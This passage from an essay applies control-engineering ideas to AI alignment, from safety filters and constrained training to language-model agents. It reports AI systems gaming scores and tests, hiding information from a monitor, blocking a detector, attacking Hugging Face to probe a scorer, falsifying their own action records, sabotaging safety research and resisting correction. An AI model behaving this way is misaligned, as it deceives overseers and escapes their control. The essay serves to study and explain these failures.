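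*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) notes that the monitor is the difficult part to design. If it switches to the backup too early, the plant loses the benefit of the better controller, and if it switches too late, the backup cannot prevent the accident.

A predictive safety filter makes this decision by checking whether the system could still reach safety after the proposed command. Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. At 40 metres from the wall, the agent proposes keeping the same speed for another second. That would leave 25 metres, which is enough to stop, so the filter allows it. If the agent then proposes the same again, only 10 metres would be left, so the filter rejects the proposal and brakes.

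*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that runtime checks of this kind can replace a prior proof that the backup controller is safe. In its simulations, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

A control barrier function corrects commands gradually. The designer defines a safety margin h that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, and requires

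dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the plant never crosses the limit. The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the one the agent proposed.

For the heated room in freezing weather, the temperature changes at a rate of P − 0.2T degrees an hour, where P is the furnace's power in kilowatts. If the limit is 30 °C, the margin is h = 30 − T. With α = 0.5 per hour, the inequality becomes

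P ≤ 0.2T + 0.5(30 − T)

| Room temperature (°C) | Highest power allowed (kW) | Power that would hold this temperature (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 25 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 28 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

At 20 °C, the filter passes a 4 kW command unchanged and reduces a 10 kW command to 9 kW. Because the limit applies to the temperature, it also covers the total effect of many small commands, which the original limit on MCAS did not.

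The guarantee depends on the model. If somebody insulates the room so that it loses only 0.1 kW per degree, the filter still allows power for the old heat loss, and an agent that always commands full power can heat the room to 37.5 °C. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) describes a safety layer for data centres that corrects an agent's commands using a thermodynamic model. The layer's reliability is likewise limited by the model's.

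### Limits and prices

Designers can also put the limit into the training problem. In a constrained decision process, the agent maximises its expected total reward subject to a limit d on the expected total of a separate cost:

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d

The usual method turns this into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

E[Σ r] − λ(E[Σ c] − d)

The training program raises the penalty weight λ while the agent breaks the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the agent stays within the limit.

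A fixed penalty weight, by contrast, lets the agent violate a restriction whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose that letting a data centre overheat for x hours a week saves 20 ln(1 + x) euros of electricity, and the designer penalises the agent 10 euros for each hour. The agent does best with one hour of overheating a week, which the designer considers acceptable. If the price of electricity triples, the savings triple too, and the agent does best with five hours. If the designer had set a limit of one hour instead of a fixed penalty, λ would rise from 10 to 30 and the agent would return to one hour.

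The limit still applies only to the average. An agent that allows 50 hours of overheating in one week out of fifty also averages one hour a week. An agent may also break the limit many times before λ rises far enough. If no policy can meet the limit, λ winds up like an integral term.

Learning from recorded data avoids constraint violations during training. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes an industrial system that solved a constrained decision process entirely offline, using one to two years of operating data.

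### Learned cooling in two buildings

Google, DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane combined several of these restrictions in a working system. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes three-month trials at a university and at a commercial building with shops and apartments. The agent chose settings for the plant that produces chilled water, including target temperatures, water flow and the number of pumps. The existing controllers continued to hold the plant at its setpoints.

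The reward was minus the energy used. Luo and colleagues also wanted to limit quantities such as water temperature, but found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" for breaking those limits. They therefore kept the limits separate from the reward. Every five minutes, the system

1. generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 fixed limits on the settings themselves;
2. predicted the energy use and 24 limited measurements for each combination, using ten neural networks;
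3. discarded any combination whose predicted measurements, with a margin for disagreement between the networks, would break a limit;
4. usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adding a penalty for disagreement, and occasionally tried another promising one.

If no combination remained, or if the agent broke a limit by too much, the plant returned to its old rule-based controller. Engineers could also switch the agent off at any time, and only Trane could switch it back on.

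The agent and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. Adjusted for weather and cooling demand, energy use under the agent was 9% lower at the university and 13% lower at the commercial building. The agent kept within the limits about as often as the old controller. Engineers had improved the old controller before the trials, so the savings over an ordinary plant might have been larger.

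Writing the limits took a lot of work. Facility managers could easily recognise a violation but struggled to list every limit in advance. Some limits conflicted and left the agent with no permitted settings, while others forbade settings that the old controller used routinely. A human-written rule set the number of chillers, because the chillers could not switch on or off more than once every two hours and the agent's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

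Google had already given an AI system direct control of cooling in several of its data centres, under human supervision (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). ITWeb reported that the local control system checked each command, and ITOps Times counted eight safety mechanisms. According to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, savings grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the system might have used predictive control. The survey treats the two building trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

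In 2025, Zhan and colleagues reported that an agent trained on past records cut energy use by 14 to 21% in a production data centre. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites this result but says that safety during exploration remains a challenge for such methods. Algorithms have advanced faster than evidence from deployment, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026).

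### Restricting the training itself

A designer who has no plant model or physical limit to work with can still restrict how far training changes an agent. With the KL divergence penalty described earlier, training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original policy

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice among actions, the best policy under this objective is

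new probability of a = original probability of a × e^(r(a)/β) / Z

where r(a) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action that the original policy never takes therefore stays impossible. If every reward lies between 0 and R, no action can become more than e^(R/β) times as likely. With R = 1 and β = 0.2, the factor is 148, and the expected harm cannot grow by more than that either, which is the same kind of guarantee a quantilizer gives. If the rewards have no cap, rare answers with enormous scores can defeat the penalty, as Kwa and colleagues showed.

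Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) object in *MONA* that KL divergence does not measure how dangerous an action is. Suppose an assistant opens 99% of its messages with "Hello" and 1% with "Hi". Changing to "Hi" every time gives a KL divergence of 4.6. Raising the chance of a destructive command from one in 1,000 to one in ten gives only 0.37. The penalty for the harmless change would be more than twelve times as large.

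Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) shortens how far ahead an agent is trained to seek reward. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can learn to prepare an exploit at one step and profit from it later. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be without seeing what it leads to, so foresight comes from the overseer's judgement instead of from a search over outcomes.

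Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which trivial code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on hidden tests. When trained with MONA, the model wrote better code, though its measured reward was lower.

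The second task was to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than an otherwise identical Welsh applicant's. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality detected almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's accuracy fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

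The third task was a small grid world in which an agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. By blocking the camera's view with one box, the agent could score with both, which increased its total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents trained over long horizons learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not.

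In the first two tasks, both methods used the same rewards at each step, so the experiments isolate the effect of the shorter horizon. But they are small, and the language model tasks had only two steps. In a fourth task, where agents bid against each other in auctions, ordinary training did not produce stable collusion, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

The overseer must not base approval on actual outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in its tone.

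MONA also rules out good plans that the overseer cannot recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant, and a human overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. MONA doesn't stop single-step exploits, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues thought in early 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, and proposed it for more capable ones.

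### When a filter works like an interlock

An interlock on a boiler is useful because it has its own sensor, is simple enough to test and acts on a limit that engineers can measure. It also rarely has to act, but it would act much more often if it were restraining an optimiser. If the reward were simply the room's temperature, an agent behind the barrier filter would keep commanding full power, and the room would stay just below 30 °C, with the safety limit serving as the setpoint.

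Something similar happened in the cooling trials. The agent sometimes tried to raise the chilled water supply to its limit of 45 °F, since warmer water takes less energy to produce. The sensors inside the chillers read 2 degrees higher than the main supply sensor, so the agent set the chillers to 47 °F, and the main sensor then read 45. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for badly calibrated sensors. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same behaviour would have made the water 2 degrees too warm.

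Frequent use also makes rare failures matter more. An interlock that fails one time in 10,000 is very reliable if a plant needs it once a year. An agent that pushes against it every five minutes does so about 105,000 times a year, so the interlock would fail about ten times a year if the failures were independent.

A learned filter is harder to keep independent. In the cooling system, the fixed limits on settings did not depend on the agent's predictions, but the same set of neural networks predicted both energy use and violations of the other limits. Searching 100,000 combinations for the lowest energy use can favour those whose violations the networks fail to predict. The margin for disagreement reduces this risk, but it does not help when all ten networks make the same mistake.

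A filter can still work when the agent adapts to it. If the limit, the measurement and the model are sound, every command that passes is safe, however the agent came to propose it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that retrains the neural controller after the backup has taken over, and then returns control to it. Adaptation becomes dangerous when the filter has a flaw that the agent can exploit. For example, an agent rewarded for warmth could overheat the room if it could aim a fan at the filter's sensor.

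The monitor in the loan task had a blind spot of this kind, because it looked for mentions of nationality and missed differences in tone. The reward for correct decisions was enough to teach the model to hide nationality in its tone, even without a penalty for mentioning it. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, it still hid the information in its tone.

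Many tasks have no physical state to limit. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a checkpoint for changes that AI agents make to cloud computing systems. The checkpoint can strictly enforce its approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is safe remains probabilistic. Farquhar and colleagues suggest limiting actions, for instance by preventing an agent from permanently deleting files, but warn that there are usually many ways to achieve the same result. An agent that can't delete files could still overwrite them, whereas a 30 °C limit on a room's temperature covers every way of overheating it because the limit applies to the result.

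## How far do the lessons reach agents built on language models?

Unlike a heating controller, an agent built on a language model acts mostly on computers. The software around the model turns its text into commands, runs them and returns the output, and the model then produces the next command. This is a feedback loop, but it has no equivalent of the target temperature set on a thermostat.

### What serves as the objective

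An agent built on a language model gets its objective from several sources. Training adjusts the model's parameters using rewards, given, for example, when its code passes automatic tests. When in use, the agent receives written instructions, including standing ones from the company that runs it (the system prompt) and a request from the user. A test or score may then determine whether the work counts as a success.

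An agent's instructions can conflict with the test used to score its work and with the behaviour rewarded in its training. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a slow program faster without changing its results, and a script scores the work by timing the program on ten sample files. The agent could get a good score by storing the ten answers in advance. That would break the instruction, but it might resemble behaviour that was rewarded in training.

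The training reward usually plays no part once the agent is at work. It has already shaped the agent's parameters, much as an engineer's tuning fixes a controller's gains, and nobody can read the reward back from those parameters. The agent may not have access to the final score either, so its behaviour can depend on clues about the score in its instructions and surroundings. A pilot can look up the selected descent rate, but people who use an agent can read only its instructions and have to infer its goal from its behaviour.

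### Agents that worked on the score

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored these attempts.

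| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

How an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. If a hypothetical model solves three of ten long tasks legitimately, fails two and cheats on five, its success rate is 30% when cheating counts as failure, 60% when the evaluator drops those five tasks and 80% when cheating counts as success. Dropping tasks also leaves less evidence. METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

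METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence the cheating rate, so the rate may be different in ordinary work.

The following month, OpenAI was running agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks when some of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they looked for ways to get a passing score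 anyway. According to METR, the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

In their reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents therefore acted on a wrong idea of the scoring rule, and an engineer who had examined only the scoring program could not have predicted what they did. This differs from mode confusion, in which the operator misunderstands the machine, because the agents misunderstood their own objective.

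The impossible tasks resemble the blocked fuel line that caused integral windup in the heated room, because in both cases no legitimate action could remove the error. An evaluator could apply an equivalent of anti-windup by giving full credit for a correct report that a task is impossible, which would give the agent a legitimate way to finish. Experiments are needed to show whether this would reduce such behaviour.

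Pursuit of a score doesn't explain everything in the incident, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others information. The evidence also has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they described as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, so the transcripts are less trustworthy than a flight recorder normally is for an accident investigator.

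In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of how learning to exploit tests affects a model's wider behaviour. The researchers gave a model information about such exploits, then trained it on real coding tasks where the exploits worked. The model learned to use them, and it also behaved worse in other situations, for instance by cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage safety research. Standard safety training improved its behaviour in conversations, but problems persisted when it worked as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still learned the exploits, but its behaviour in other situations did not worsen in the same way.

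The researchers had supplied the knowledge of the exploits and chosen vulnerable tasks, so the study shows that this can happen, but not how often. Still, a faulty reward for a language model can change behaviour on tasks that the reward never scored, whereas a badly placed thermostat doesn't make the building's other controllers worse. The instructions given during training can affect how far the change spreads.

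### Formal control theory for alignment

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, should draw more on formal control theory. Many findings about alignment come from tests on particular models and are hard to generalise, and researchers rarely study how different safeguards affect one another. Perrier proposes a ten-layer scheme, running from computer hardware through training and outputs to society, in which researchers specify where each safeguard acts and what it can measure.

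His worked example treats training as a control problem. The state w is the list of the model's parameters, the control u is the update at each training step, and the controller should keep a score y, such as a measure of toxic language, close to a target. Without the random noise, the equations are

new w = w − u

y = cᵀw

where c lists how strongly each parameter affects the score. A quadratic cost and the LQG method then give the best update.

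With a single parameter and c = 2, a target score of 10 requires w = 5. If w starts at 3 and each update removes half the remaining difference, the score goes from 6 to 8, then 9, then 9.5. (Perrier's printed formula steers the parameters towards zero, so it reaches the target only if w measures their deviation from the desired values.)

This requires the engineer to know c. In a real network with billions of parameters, the effect of each parameter depends on the others, so no fixed list describes these effects well. Different parameter settings can also give the same score. With two parameters and a score of w₁ + w₂, for example, (5, 5) and (105, −95) both score 10. A controller that receives only the score can't distinguish them, and random noise could gradually move the model from one to the other without causing any error. Developers can read every parameter of their own model, but they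 can't tell from this which values produce good behaviour.

Perrier presents this as a toy model and addresses the objection that real systems are too complex for such methods. He replies that control theory has tools for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can give useful insights and safety bounds. He also addresses the objection that agents will exploit any formal objective, answering that every method based on optimisation has this problem and that engineers can design for the worst case.

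Designing for the worst case requires a limit on how bad things can get. An engineer can plan for an actuator up to 20% too strong because tests and experience support that figure. There is no comparable figure for how far a score might overrate an answer an agent hasn't found yet. Perrier's layers are more immediately useful because they make researchers consider, for example, whether a change to the training data will make an output filter less effective.

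### Correcting course as models change

Feedback itself may be more useful than the formal methods. Developers retrain models repeatedly, and future models may learn continually or help to train their successors, so small changes in behaviour could accumulate. A ship whose compass is one degree off misses its port by about 52 km after sailing 3,000 km. If the navigator finds the ship's position every 100 km and resets the course for the port, the ship misses by less than 2 km, even with the same faulty compass.

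By this reasoning, developers can start with an imperfect objective if they test the model's behaviour after each round of training and correct any drift before it grows. This requires tests that detect the important kinds of drift and training methods that reliably reverse it, but not a complete theory of how the model changes. Developers can also pause between rounds to think, which plant operators often can't do, because a reactor that heats itself keeps heating in the meantime.

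But a navigator knows where the port is, while people often don't know what they would want an AI system to do in circumstances nobody has encountered yet. The system may also influence what they come to want. Their corrections are then a less dependable reference than a position on a chart. This is a reason not to rely on feedback alone, but developers still need some way to take account of what people learn about their own wishes.

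Measuring the distance from the goal is just as hard. If developers could measure it reliably, they could train the model on that measure directly, and a sophisticated controller might add little. Without a reliable measure, feedback keeps the model close to whatever the tests measure.

An agent may also interfere with the correction, whereas the water in a tank never disables the level controller. Suppose the agent chooses actions using an estimate of what people want, which people can revise. The actions it would choose after a revision look worse under the current estimate than the ones it would choose now, so a plan that prevents the revision can score higher than one that allows it.

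Using a measurement to correct a system can also ruin the measurement. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol. It partly credited OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, since such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Developers therefore have good reason to keep some measurements out of training, even if using them would make the next model look better.

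### The specification inside an organisation

So far the objective has been a reward, an instruction or a score. System safety engineering studies hazards in a whole system, including its operators and managers, and its specifications also cover who may change a limit, who receives an alarm and who can stop the machine. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI seven lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field. One is that nearly all serious accidents involving software over some twenty years resulted from flawed requirements, not coding errors. The Amsterdam and 737 MAX crashes fit this description.

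A system's reliability therefore does not determine whether it is safe. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of weather forecasts in aviation, which are sometimes wrong but seldom dangerous, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. A facial recognition system may identify people very accurately and still do great harm if its owner uses it to persecute them.

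According to Leveson, a controller needs a goal with safety limits, ways to observe and affect the process, and a model of how the process behaves. Dobbe uses these conditions to analyse a Dutch scandal in which officials used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The system used illegitimate data and had no safeguards, and its model of the process left out how a false accusation affects a family. Even with a more accurate classifier, families would have needed an effective way to challenge the remaining mistakes.

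In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three hazard analysis methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They based the company on documents that real developers have published. These documents describe technical safeguards in some detail, but often don't name the people responsible for them. For example, they describe rules on which commands an agent may run, but not who writes and updates those rules. They name someone who can extend an agent's deployment, but nobody who can reduce it. Real companies may have people in these roles without saying so publicly.

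Even with the right people in place, a command to stop an agent can come too late. The researchers questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. An agent that makes one change every 20 seconds would make 90 changes in that time.

Safeguards can also weaken together. In the imaginary company, the same group of policies sets the agent's instructions, its permissions, the review rules and the alarm thresholds, so pressure to work faster may loosen all of them. Suppose four independent safeguards each catch 90% of dangerous changes, so one change in 10,000 gets through. If each slips to 70%, about 81 in 10,000 get through, although no single safeguard has failed. A new model can also weaken the safeguards overnight if the monitoring is still calibrated for the old one. And a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the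 explanation instead of checking the code independently.

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of this happens at a real company, and they used language models to suggest some of the scenarios. Their method for studying gradual drift assumes that people and machines do their best under imperfect conditions. The agents that falsified their records in July don't fit that assumption, so the analysis probably understates what such agents could do.

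Accident investigators at Texas City and Amsterdam examined similar questions about organisations. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of agent misbehaviour, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned changes addressed the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and the developer may have released another model by then.

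### Which accident lessons have a counterpart

Making the objective visible is one lesson developers can apply now. After the Strasbourg crash, investigators wanted pilots to see the selected target and its unit. An evaluator can tell an agent how it will be scored and which methods are prohibited, and monitor its written reasoning for misunderstandings. In the July incident, the mistaken assumption about the scorer appeared in the written reasoning. These measures cover only the part of the objective that people wrote down, since there is no display for the tendencies that training produced.

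Hidden tests and outside evaluators provide a form of independent measurement for these agents too, but they are weaker than a second altimeter, partly because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Outside evaluators are also not fully independent. OpenAI had to approve METR's June report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

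Developers can limit an agent's authority by restricting its network access, its permissions and the changes it can make without human approval. The 737 MAX crashes showed that such limits must cover the combined effect of many actions. In Carlucci and colleagues' imaginary company, reviewers assess each code change separately, so a series of acceptable changes could gradually weaken security. OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents had a similar weakness, because the agents could still communicate through a shared service.

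Other lessons are harder to apply. The safety filters described earlier need a model of the plant, such as the formula for a car's stopping distance. When an agent changes a large program, the effects may depend on other software, later changes and how people use the program, and no comparable formula predicts them.

A limit also requires something to measure. One requirement in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis is that safeguards always match or exceed the abilities of the model in use. The rule is sensible, but a company has to know those abilities to follow it, and METR's estimates for one model ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours. Measuring whether people could regain control of an agent that resisted them is even harder.

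Engineers also test a machine over a range of conditions and then keep it within that range. A general-purpose agent takes on tasks that nobody listed in advance, and the next version of its model may behave differently on all of them. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla's driver assistance system could not recognise a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe argues that Tesla needed either to make such situations detectable or to confine the system to places where its errors could do no harm. A company can confine an agent by letting it edit only a few kinds of file, in a project the company can restore from a backup, and extending that range as tests allow. Dobbe thinks that building a simpler system may be more logical than restricting a general-purpose one for many safety-critical uses.
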